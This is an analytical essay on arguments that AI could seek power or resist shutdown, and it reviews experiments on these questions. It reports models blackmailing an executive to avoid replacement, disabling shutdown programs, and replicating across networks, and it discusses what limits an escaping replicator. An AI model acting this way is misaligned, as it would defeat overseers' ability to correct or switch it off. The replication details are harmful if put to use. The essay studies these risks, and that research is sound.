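Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that even AI systems with harmless goals will behave harmfully unless people design them carefully. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so it would try to stop people from unplugging it. It would also try to break into other machines and take resources. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", meaning they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

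*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) divides the argument into two claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on an island. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate goals help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom lists survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. People could be an obstacle to such an agent, either because they threaten it or because it could use the matter they are made of for something else.

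Buterin relies on this reasoning when he appeals to instrumental convergence in *My techno-optimism*. He admits the hypothesis is speculative but gives it some weight because it has survived more than a decade of scrutiny.

The argument depends on several conditions. The AI must have a goal that extends into the future, since a program that answers one question and stops gains nothing by surviving. It must understand that people might switch it off. Gaining resources must be worth the effort, and fighting people for them must work better than cooperating. Bostrom accepts that the drawbacks of gaining resources matter, and that agents facing rivals of similar power may not find expansion worthwhile. But he doubts that a modest goal is enough to make an AI safe. An agent told to make 32 paperclips might keep acquiring equipment to check that it had made 32, if checking had no downside for it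 and it had no better option.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) expressed part of this argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They study an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward for each. An optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. If it goes left, somebody switches it off for good. If it goes right, it can enter a red room or a blue room and stay there forever. Only the average reward over the long run matters, so the agent should head for whichever of the three outcomes pays most. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these outcomes:

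| Switched off | Red room | Blue room | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Right |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Right |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Right |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Left |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Left |

Going right is best in four cases out of six. With ten rooms on the right, it would be best in ten cases out of eleven.

The proof takes any assignment of rewards that makes left best and swaps the reward for being switched off with the reward for the red room, which makes right best. Every case for left therefore has a matching case for right. Right is also best when the blue room has the highest reward, so it is best more often than left. The theorem extends this to any set of outcomes that contains a copy of another set plus additional outcomes. In the video game Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of lasting outcomes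 available. An optimal player would therefore avoid the ghost under most reward functions, even though most of these functions look nothing like the game's usual score.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure it roughly as the best reward available from a position, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the average is 1/2 for an agent that is switched off and 2/3 for one that can choose between two rooms, so in this example an agent that avoids shutdown is also seeking power.

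The theorem shows that avoiding shutdown doesn't require a human-like urge to live. But the mathematics doesn't treat shutdown as special. It also implies that a robot that can stand anywhere in a room will probably not settle in the exact centre, because the centre is only one of many places it could end up. Turner and colleagues assume optimal policies, although they acknowledge that even superhuman systems rarely have them in complicated environments. They expect their main conclusions to hold more widely, but they have not proved this or established when an agent that seeks power in their sense would take power away from others.

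The word "most" is also less alarming than it sounds, because it gives equal weight to every way of shuffling the rewards, and developers don't choose rewards at random. The theorem is worrying only to the extent that developers can't specify what they want accurately, or that training produces goals they didn't specify.

### Gallow's reply

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent would have desires, drawn at random from all possible desires. He then asks which actions the agent would be more likely to choose than chance would suggest.

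Gallow first separates what would be useful to have from what it makes sense to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but he doesn't try to become one because it would take too much time and probably fail. An agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to develop new technology first, because that would delay the milk.

Gallow proves that if an agent with random desires faces a single choice between two actions, it is equally likely to prefer either one. With three actions, the agent has at least a one in four chance of choosing each, provided it can care about the actions themselves as well as their results. So if the agent could accept shutdown, resist or bargain, random desires alone would not make acceptance very unlikely.

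He does find some biases. The agent is more likely to favour actions that leave less to chance, and in many decisions it is more likely to keep its desires than to change them. When it makes a series of decisions, it is also more likely to choose actions that allow more choices later, as in the example of the two rooms. But keeping options open is different from staying alive. Suppose an agent can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and faces the same choice again each time it survives. Many plans begin with pulling the trigger and only one begins with the safe option, so an agent with random desires will probably pull the trigger.

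Even the bias towards keeping one's desires is controversial. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If you plan to learn the piano and then lose interest, you haven't neglected the means to any goal you still have. This seems right about rationality, but it offers limited reassurance, because developers who train an agent for month-long projects will favour versions that don't lose interest halfway through.

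Gallow shows that very little follows from intelligence plus random desires, which is a serious problem for anyone who thinks disaster is the default. But real AI systems do not get random desires. A company that wants an agent to run a warehouse for a year will train it on goals that it can reach only if it keeps working and has enough resources, while a company that wants an agent to fetch milk will not. The case for conflict depends on which kind of goal training produces, and a theorem about all possible goals cannot settle that.

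Conflict could also be mild. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that AI systems might want some power without wanting it enough to seek human extinction. Countries often want power too, but they don't destroy every competitor, partly because they may care somewhat about people elsewhere. But countries also hold back because their neighbours can retaliate, so the comparison is less reassuring if one side is vastly stronger.

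### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that intelligence leads to any particular goal. He argues that competition will decide which AI systems spread, and that the successful ones will tend to be selfish. He uses three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection:

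- **Variation:** AI systems differ, for example in their goals or how well they plan.
- **Retention:** new systems resemble earlier ones. Companies modify old models, reuse training data and copy successful designs, so this doesn't require anything like giving birth.
- **Differential fitness:** some kinds of system spread faster than others because more people buy, copy or imitate them.

All three conditions are easy to satisfy. Hendrycks notes that web browsers satisfy them, since Chrome spread while people abandoned Internet Explorer, and Microsoft then built its next browser on the same technology as Chrome.

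Hendrycks imagines companies giving their agents different limits. A careful company tells its agent never to break the law, while a less responsible one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will sometimes do better, and other companies will copy it. Even a small advantage is enough for the lax kind to become far more common. Suppose the two kinds start out equal in number, and companies increase their use of the lax kind by 10 per cent a month while their use of the strict kind stays the same. The lax agents will make up 76 per cent of the total after a year and 91 per cent after two.

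The direction of selection depends on what people reward, though. If fines made companies reduce their use of lax agents by 5 per cent a month instead, the lax share would fall from 50 to 35 per cent in a year. Hendrycks accepts that rules and cooperation could resist the pressure, but he thinks competition will often be stronger.

The analogy with evolution is weakest where people do the selecting. A wild animal's traits spread if they help it to have surviving young, whether or not they suit anyone else. Farmers have bred sheep and cattle for thousands of years by keeping the ones that suited them, and the animals became easier to control. The way companies choose between AI models is closer to this breeding than to natural selection. Hendrycks replies that a model can also spread by only appearing useful, and people do adopt things that harm them, including addictive apps. A company may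 also be happy with an agent that benefits it at everyone else's expense.

Inheritance works differently too. A developer can replace a faulty model for all its customers at once, whereas a sheep breeder can't remove an unwanted gene from every living sheep overnight. If a few companies supply most of the models, selection will also have less variation to work on than the number of running agents suggests. A bad trait is therefore easier to correct once noticed, but more dangerous if missed.

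The word "selfish" also obscures a gap in the argument. Hendrycks uses it for behaviour that helps a system spread at others' expense, whatever the system intends, and he says that an AI that takes over someone's job often qualifies. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives another example, in which AI systems help people develop more intelligent AI that is harder to understand. These systems count as selfish because they have reduced human control, even though they may have done exactly what the researchers asked. The same definition would cover the power loom, which replaced hand weavers. But Hendrycks also concludes that the most influential agents will have no motivation to cooperate with humans. The spread of Chrome does not support this much stronger claim, because Chrome became dominant without acquiring any goals of its own.

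Selection may well produce harmful AI systems, because harmful products often sell. It would be more likely to produce systems whose interests compete with ours if people stopped doing the selecting, for example if AI systems designed their successors or spread without human help. Which systems survived could then depend more on their tendency to spread than on whether anyone wanted them.

### Losing influence to obedient systems

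*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any rival. It argues that AI could slowly erode human influence over the systems that run society, such as the economy and the state, until the loss became a catastrophe. Existing trends and incentives could be enough to cause this, without a sudden leap in AI ability or an openly hostile system.

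A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages has a practical reason to keep people healthy, educated and in work, whatever its ministers believe. If AI did most paid work, and a few companies that owned the AI paid most of the tax, the government would still have elections to win, but it would have less to lose by neglecting its citizens and more to lose by annoying the companies. This could happen without anyone planning it, as each employer replaced its clerks because a competitor had done so, and even if every AI system did what its owner wanted.

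*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and not caused by any single agent. It describes a version in which AI displaces people from paid work until they can't afford basic necessities. The paper's remedies concern how society adopts AI and meets people's needs, because there is no single dangerous system to fix.

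The early steps of this argument are plausible if AI becomes better and cheaper than people at nearly all work. It is harder to show that institutions would stop serving people they no longer needed, or that people would fail to act while they still had influence. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments listen to them carefully because they vote and own property. But pensioners also have allies among workers, who expect to retire one day and want pensions to continue, whereas a whole population without economic power would have no such allies.

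*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption needs more defence than it usually gets, because mass unemployment could lead voters to restrict AI and leave companies with too few customers to pay for the next generation of models. Gradual change also gives people time to notice the problem, though they might struggle to agree on when it had become serious.

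Every AI system involved in this route could be a tool in Buterin's sense, with no goals beyond those its owner set. The route therefore weakens the claim that AI is exceptional because it may become a new kind of mind. It also limits what his advice to build tools can achieve, because one person with excellent tools may replace fifty people without them.

AI might still be exceptional in how much human work it could replace. The power loom replaced people in one trade, and many of their children found work in others. AI could eventually replace people in nearly every trade, including the new ones. Someone could accept the exception on that ground while rejecting the idea that AI is a new species. However, how much work a technology replaces is a matter of degree, so this exception would be less clear-cut than the one Buterin describes.

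### The case that AI would not want anything

Andreessen rejects the idea of a rival AI. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he calls the belief that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error. He thinks AI will no more come alive than a toaster will. He argues that evolution shaped animals to fight for survival, but AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control.

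Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, has made a more careful version of the case, including in a 2019 article with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because humans have both, and that humans have the drive because they evolved as social animals. In their view, a machine without that history would have no such drive unless somebody built it in, and nobody has a good reason to.

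Gallow mentions two doubts that strengthen this position, though he sets both aside for the sake of argument. First, clever technology might perform tasks without wanting anything, as a route planner does. Second, if developers train a system to do a particular task, it is more likely to end up wanting to do that task than wanting something strange. Developers also test their models and retrain them when they misbehave. Anyone who predicts that AI will still compete with people needs to explain where the competing goal comes from.

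Like LeCun, Bostrom warns against assuming that machines have human motives. He borrows an example from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who noted that old science-fiction magazines showed giant insect-like aliens carrying off women in torn dresses, which assumes that aliens would share the artist's tastes. Bostrom also avoids Omohundro's word "drives", because people fill in their tax returns without having any drive to do so. They do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with other things they want. He thinks an AI might resist shutdown because being shut down would similarly interfere with its goals.

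The disagreement is about whether an AI would protect itself as a means to its goals. In a 2019 online debate with LeCun, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that a robot told to fetch coffee can't do so if it is dead. LeCun replied that sensible designers would build in safeguards and correct the objective when something went wrong. This is a claim about engineering, and it could be true of most robots but not all.

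Andreessen's version is weaker because a system doesn't have to be alive to steer towards an outcome that people don't want. The toaster is safe mainly because it can't plan, not because it's lifeless. His objection also doesn't apply to the argument about gradual disempowerment, which doesn't assume that AI wants anything.

### Laboratory tests of self-preservation

Researchers have tested whether AI models will protect themselves when nobody has told them to. The best-known experiment is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), much of whose text appears in an appendix to *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). Anthropic gave models from several developers control of an email account at an invented company, along with an ordinary business goal. In one scenario, the model read emails showing that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that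 he was having an affair. The model could accept the decision or use the affair to blackmail him.

Several leading models chose blackmail in most runs of this scenario. Models from every major developer in the study behaved harmfully at least some of the time. In other scenarios, models committed corporate espionage and, in an extreme case, took actions that could have led to someone's death. Telling the models not to do such things reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to deliberate strategic reasoning rather than confusion, and said it knew of no comparable case in real use at the time.

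Critics replied that the set-up was artificial. Anthropic had put the compromising emails where the model would find them and closed off most of the harmless alternatives. A model trained on thousands of thrillers might continue the story in the obvious way. Anthropic acknowledged that the scenarios were contrived, but it also found that Claude blackmailed much more often when it wrote that the situation was real than when it wrote that it was probably being tested. This makes the objection that Claude was only continuing a story less convincing, although what a model writes about its reasons is imperfect evidence of why it acted.

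The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often an agent would do this in an ordinary office. They do show that the behaviour can appear without anyone building it in. But some models resorted to blackmail even when their replacement would pursue the same goal. Instrumental convergence doesn't explain this well, because the goal would have been equally safe either way. Imitation of how people, or fictional computers, behave under threat explains it better.

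Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a simpler test in 2025. It gave models a series of basic maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down before they finished. Some models, most often OpenAI's o3, altered or disabled the shutdown program so they could continue. Explicitly telling o3 to allow the shutdown made this much rarer but did not always prevent it.

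Two researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions didn't make clear whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more. When they stated clearly that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested complied. In a later paper, Palisade found that some newer models still interfered with the shutdown despite clear instructions, and that small changes in wording greatly changed how often they did.

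This is closer to Russell's coffee robot, since the shutdown would have stopped the model from finishing its task. A simple explanation is that developers reward models for getting past obstacles, such as a missing file or a broken program, and the model may treat a shutdown program as another obstacle. LeCun could reasonably call this an engineering fault, but it makes machines harder to switch off, roughly as Omohundro predicted, and it doesn't require anything like a will to live.

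Developers' models have since done better on these tests. Anthropic reported later in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever behaved this way in its blackmail scenarios. It also reported that the model often recognised when it was being tested, so the model may have behaved better partly for that reason.

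## Copying, speed and self-replication

Switching off a misbehaving model solves the problem only if no other copy is running. A model is a set of files, so people can run many copies at once, and a capable enough model might copy itself. Models can also work much faster than people. Older machines had each of these properties to some degree, though people often cite them together to argue that AI differs in kind. Each property can lead to harm even if the AI has no goals of its own.

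### Copying

Training a surgeon takes more than ten years, and training a second one takes just as long. Training a large language model is slow and expensive too, but a second copy has all the same skills and costs almost nothing beyond the computer it runs on.

Ordinary software has always been easy to copy. A chess engine that can beat the world champion fits on a phone, and millions of people can have it, but each copy can only play chess. General models are new in how many skills come with each copy. An additional copy can translate, write software or answer letters, depending on where workers are short.

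The main limit on the number of copies is computing power, and a rough calculation suggests that anyone who can train a model can also run a great many copies of it. A model handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, running the model takes about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) per parameter, the parameters being the adjustable numbers inside the model. Training takes about six, because working backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter adds about four.

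Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, list Meta's Llama 3.1 70B as having 70 billion parameters and more than 15 trillion tokens of training data. Suppose a cluster of computers trains such a model on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds:

- **Training:** 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations
- **Power of the cluster:** 6.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ 7.78 million = 8.1 × 10¹⁷ operations a second
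- **Running the model:** 2 × 70 billion = 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token
- **Output:** 8.1 × 10¹⁷ ÷ 1.4 × 10¹¹ = 5.8 million tokens a second

The cluster can run about 580,000 workers if each produces 10 tokens a second. The model's size doesn't affect this number, because a model twice as large would need a cluster twice as powerful to train in 90 days, but each token would also take twice as much computation to produce.

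The calculation assumes a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every token. It also assumes that the hardware is as efficient at running the model as at training it. This is generous, because a model writes one token at a time and the chips can spend much of that time fetching parameters from memory instead of calculating. At a tenth of that efficiency, the cluster would run about 58,000 workers. The calculation also leaves out the text the workers have to read.

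Calling an agent a "worker" is also generous, because it may write several pages of reasoning to settle something a clerk would settle at a glance, and still be wrong. Even so, a company that finishes training a useful model can put the equivalent of a large workforce on a job the next day, which no employer has been able to do with people.

In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, says there could soon be billions of AI agents that think much faster than people. A billion agents running at 10 tokens a second each would need about 1,700 clusters like the one above, or 17,000 at a tenth of the efficiency. Copying alone therefore doesn't make the forecast plausible, because it also depends on far more hardware, better chips or smaller models.

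Copying would matter even if every copy were a tool. A government that wanted to read everybody's messages used to need an enormous number of people to read them, any of whom might object or talk to a journalist. The cluster above could process about 500 billion tokens a day, enough to read the messages of 100 million people if each wrote 5,000 tokens a day. This is one of the dangers Buterin worries about.

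For most other work, though, more copies help only if they can work without approval. Half a million drafting assistants are no better than a thousand if only a thousand people can read the drafts. Copying therefore makes autonomy much more powerful, but it doesn't give a system interests of its own. If training had already produced an unwanted goal, every copy would have it. The copies would also tend to make the same mistakes, whereas in a firm with many human accountants, one might notice what another has missed.

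### Speed

A token is about three-quarters of an English word on average, so an AI worker that produces 10 tokens a second writes 450 words a minute. Most people read about 240 words a minute and type far fewer. The AI worker can also run around the clock, so it could write about 650,000 words in a day.

A company can, to some extent, run fewer AI workers at a higher speed. The table shows how many workers the same cluster could run at each speed, assuming the hardware can produce a single stream of text that quickly.

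| Efficiency of running the model, compared with training | Workers at 10 tokens a second | Workers at 100 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 580,000 | 58,000 |
| One tenth | 58,000 | 5,800 |

AI's speed at writing is an advantage only when writing is the slow part of a task. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, these models can write detailed step-by-step instructions for a biology experiment within seconds, while a human expert needs several hours. But the Institute still had to have some of the experiments carried out in a laboratory to find out whether the instructions worked.

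Suppose the expert needs four hours to write the protocol and the cells then take five days to grow. If a model writes the protocol instantly, the total falls from 124 hours to 120, a saving of about 3 per cent. Gwern described the same effect when the delay comes from human approval rather than cells. Many copies of the model could plan a hundred experiments for the laboratory to run side by side, which helps if nobody knows which one will work, but much less if each experiment depends on the result of the last.

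Institutions also cause delays. A court may give the other side a month to reply, however quickly an AI drafted the claim. A drug trial that has to show whether patients are still alive after two years will take at least two years. Parliament could shorten the time for a reply, and an official could use AI to read applications faster, but nobody can shorten the trial's two-year follow-up without learning less from it.

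Developers avoid some of the waiting by letting models practise in simulations. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* compares these to video games in which a model can try billions of actions and learn from its score. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, mastered chess in four hours this way. This works for chess because a computer can apply the rules perfectly. Nobody has an equally accurate simulation of a sick patient or a nervous customer, so a model trained on simulated ones still needs testing on real ones. How much this testing slows progress matters most when AI systems work on AI research.

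Earlier machines were also much faster than people at particular tasks. For decades, trading software has bought and sold shares faster than anyone could follow, and the losses at Knight Capital show that speed can do harm even when a program has no aims beyond its instructions. AI would extend this problem to many more kinds of work, which is a large change but still one of degree.

AI's speed gives it the greatest advantage over people in contests that take place entirely on computers. An AI intruder that needs three hours to move through a company's network could finish before the security team arrives in the morning. Speed would help the same AI less in building a factory, because it would still have to wait for the concrete to set.

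### What AI would add to the computer worm

Computer worms have spread without help since the 1980s, though this ability may make a program sound more like a living thing than speed alone does. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a worm that reached thousands of computers, by a common estimate about a tenth of those on the internet. He had programmed it to sometimes copy itself onto computers that already seemed infected, so that a false report of infection would not stop it. The copies piled up until many machines were too slow to use. The worm had no goals, and most of the damage came from Morris's misjudgement.

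The theoretical biologist alexwasburne argues in *A Biologist's Guide to Self-Replicating AI* that replicating tools are not new, since obsidian blades and telephones spread and changed over time with people's help. This is true in a loose sense, but blades spread only if people wanted more of them, whereas Morris's worm spread against the wishes of almost everyone who had it.

Self-replication therefore can't be what makes AI exceptional. An AI worm would be new if it could adapt to obstacles its author had not foreseen, or pay for the computers it used. Morris's worm had a few ways of entering a computer, and it could no longer spread once administrators had closed them. An AI system might look for another way in. It might also rent computers, so that nobody would find an intruder on their machine. A worm with both abilities would be much harder to get rid of, though it might still have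 no goals of its own.

### Tests of self-replication

Pan and colleagues claimed in December 2024 that two AI systems had already crossed a "red line" by replicating themselves. The researchers told each system to make a running copy of itself on the local device, and counted a trial as a success if a separate, working copy existed at the end. A system built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B succeeded in nine of ten trials and one built on Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in five, and neither system refused in any trial.

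The claim is open to dispute because the systems had nearly everything they needed. Their own files were in the folder where they started, and the computer was powerful enough to run two copies. An engineer could write a short program to do the same job. There were also only ten trials, so five successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 20 to 80 per cent.

Some of the failures were basic. In one, the Llama system started a dummy program and treated it as the copy's "brain". In another, a system shut down the model it was running on. Pan and colleagues also report that a system copied itself to avoid being shut down, but it did so because they had added code telling it to replicate when a shutdown signal arrived. This result is evidence about ability and provides very little evidence about whether a system would want to survive.

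In a follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), the team replied that earlier evaluations had tested only separate parts of the process, while theirs required a system to replicate from start to finish. They are right that a system could pass tests of each part and still fail to replicate. But a test in which the system starts with its own files and a suitable computer doesn't show that it can acquire them, or keep a copy running for long when the computer's owner objects.

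RepliBench, a set of tests the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, covers more of these stages. Its tasks fall into four categories: obtaining a model's files, obtaining computing power, installing a copy, and keeping the copy running. They include passing banks' identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. The Institute tracked results on 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and two models had exceeded 60 per cent by the summer of 2025.

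The UK AI Security Institute warns that these tasks are simpler than their real equivalents, and it thought the models of 2025 were unlikely to replicate under real conditions. The models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install copies and keep them running. In a real attempt, a model would also have to complete all the stages in order without anyone noticing. If it had a 60 per cent chance at each of four stages, and the chances were independent, it would complete all four 13 per cent of the time. It could retry some stages, but each failure might alert somebody. The Institute also had no evidence of a model trying to replicate without being told to.

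In May 2026 Palisade Research, the group that ran the shutdown tests, reported that models had replicated across a network. Each model had to break into another computer, install a model there, and start it with the same instructions. The researchers had deliberately left weaknesses in the target computers.

| Model making the copy | Model it copied | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 6 to 19 per cent |
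| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33 per cent |
| GPT-5.4 | A Qwen model | 33 per cent |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | A Qwen model | 81 per cent |

Antena 3's *Autoreplicarea inteligenței artificiale nu mai e SF* explains that Claude and GPT installed Qwen because their own files are not public, so the highest figure doesn't show that a model copied itself. To do that, Claude would first have to steal its files from Anthropic, which the experiment didn't test. The experiment also tested whether a copy could continue spreading. After a single instruction, Qwen3.6-27B spread across computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each copy attacking the next target. The researchers then stopped it.

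According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the success rate for self-replication rose within a year from 6 to 81 per cent for Anthropic's models and from 0 to 33 per cent for OpenAI's. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, a business-school specialist in AI adoption, told Live Science that the system was "a worm with a planner attached". That seems a good description, as earlier worms lacked a planner. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, said that the test environments were often very soft targets, and that the results might look much less frightening on a company network with even moderate monitoring.

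### Replication on household devices

Palisade's models needed powerful processors, which are fairly scarce and usually monitored by their owners. Anthropic's security researchers therefore asked whether an AI could run on cheap, unmonitored devices. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) suggest that small models may be only months away from replicating across devices such as smart ovens and unbranded Android TV boxes.

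As part of their evidence, they ran a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 TV boxes that cost about $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a reply of 1,000 tokens would take 43 minutes. This was about 25 times slower than the workers in the copying calculation.

They also tested whether small models could adapt. One with nine billion parameters got itself running on eight of nine types of hardware. When each generation of copies passed notes to the next, the success rate rose from about 45 per cent to 84 per cent in the best case, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic*. Later copies did better because of what earlier copies had found out, without anyone retraining the model, and this is the clearest sign in any of these tests of something an ordinary worm can't do.

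Zhou and Freeman tested the complete process on a simulated network of eight devices. GLM-5.2, a much larger open model, reached all eight in four of five trials, and no other open model they tested did. Zhou and Freeman had removed the password protection, and La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) quotes them calling the result an upper bound on real-world success.

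The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records the objection that the experiments did not show self-replication because the controlling model ran elsewhere. The objection is serious because the models that could run on the boxes could not complete the process, and the model that could complete it was too large for the boxes. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge that no model could yet do both. They expected small models to catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if progress continued at its usual rate, but they were extrapolating from a test without passwords. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has some commercial interest in warnings about open ones. It did say that no fully autonomous "rogue replicator" existed yet, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices*.

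### What limits replication

Size is the most obvious difference between an AI system and an ordinary worm. Slammer, a worm that spread around the world within minutes in 2003, was 376 bytes long. One of the models in Palisade's experiment was about 119 gigabytes, roughly 300 million times as large. Sending it once would take about 13 hours over a connection that uploads 20 megabits a second. O'Reilly compares moving 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new victim to walking through a china shop swinging a ball and chain.

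A smaller model is easier to move, but it is less capable and runs slowly on cheap hardware. According to TecnoAndroid, a nine-billion-parameter model would need one to two days for each round of copying. Kimwolf, an ordinary network of hijacked devices, infected over two million machines, mostly TV boxes. Together, they would provide about as much computing power as 40 H100s, the chips that companies use in AI data centres. In groups of 15, two million boxes could run about 133,000 copies of Anthropic's 26-billion-parameter model, each writing a word roughly every three seconds. That might be enough to send fraudulent emails, but it would be too slow for anything that needed quick decisions.

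A copy could rent computers instead of stealing them, but then it would need money. If a suitable processor costs $2 an hour, the copy must earn $48 a day to keep running, and more if it wants a second copy. It would struggle to earn this honestly if the model's files are public, because anyone could run the same model for the cost of the processor and would have little reason to pay more. A replicator would therefore probably depend on fraud, theft or a human backer. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports that Zhou and Freeman mention a model that scams people for computing credits as one possible form.

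Server companies may also check customers' identities. Playtech's *Un AI scăpat de sub control are și el o problemă* notes that the first models tested on RepliBench struggled with such checks, but that a person can remove this obstacle by giving an agent a budget and an account. It concludes that the cost of computing is a barrier but not an absolute one, because a system could use hijacked machines instead.

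Whether the number of copies grows or shrinks depends on how quickly defenders find and remove them. If a copy succeeds in a third of its attempts, as Qwen3.6-27B did, and can attack two computers before somebody removes it, it will leave 0.67 new copies on average and the population will die out. If it can attack four, it will leave 1.33 and the population will grow. Defenders can therefore stop a replicator without finding every copy, if they find copies quickly enough.

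Mirai, an ordinary worm that infected household devices, provides some evidence of how quickly infections can be cleared. When internet providers quarantined customers with infected devices, 92 per cent of the infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74 per cent when nobody notified the customers, La Nouvelle Tribune reports. At a steady rate, clearing 92 per cent in 14 days means halving the number of infections about every 3.8 days. An AI worm cleared at that rate would keep growing only if it doubled in less than 3.8 days. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of "days", which is close to that threshold. An AI worm might be harder to clear than Mirai if it learned to hide, or easier if its large transfers made it easier to detect.

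Replication also needs a trigger, and in all these tests researchers supplied it by telling the models to replicate. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence told Live Science that the realistic danger for now is criminals using agents to speed up familiar attacks. If a criminal released a self-replicating agent, it would be a tool at first, but the criminal might be unable to recall it, just as Morris could not recall his worm. No developer could correct its copies by updating the model, and selection would favour the copies that spread best.

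Buterin's soft pause applies to industrial hardware, so it would not affect such a replicator if it ran on household devices. This weakness is minor while two million TV boxes have only as much computing power as 40 data-centre chips, but it would grow if small models became much more capable.

The limits are weakest inside an AI company, where the model's files, powerful chips and the software to run them are already in place. Matthew Gray, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told TechCrunch that unauthorised copying may be more likely there than on the open internet, according to Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*. A copy would not have to pay for its processor or move its files past anyone else's security team. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes full escape, which remained hypothetical in October 2026,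 from breaking into other people's systems and breaking out of a test environment, both of which AI agents had done by then. A model that copied itself within its developer's data centre would not have fully escaped, since the company could still cut the power, but the company would first have to notice the extra copy.

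## AI that improves AI

AI developers increasingly use their own models to do AI research. If each model helps build a better one, which then helps even more, progress could accelerate. This process, called recursive self-improvement, is a major reason some people expect AI to overtake humans within a few years.

The statistician I. J. Good described AI that improves AI in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, although he added that it would have to be docile enough to tell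 people how to control it.

An intelligence explosion is less certain to follow than Good thought. Even if a machine were better than people at designing machines, each improvement could be harder than the last. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that progress could also be held back by a shortage of something that intelligence alone can't supply, such as chips or data.

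The name came later, probably from Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2001. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), he meant improvement in a system's capacity to improve, not just in how well it does its task. A chess program that adjusts itself to play better chess wouldn't count, because playing better chess doesn't make it better at adjusting itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies the term to a whole research operation of people, AI agents, automatic tests and computers, as long as the gains from one round help produce the next, so no program has to rewrite its own code.

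### The shrinking human share

Suppose a researcher wants to train the next model with less computing power. If AI is only an aid, she has the idea, plans the experiments and interprets the results, while a model writes some of the code. If AI works under her direction, she gives an agent the question, it designs and runs the experiments, and she decides whether to use the results. If AI works alone, it detects that training wastes computing power, finds and tests a fix, and builds it into the next model without human approval.

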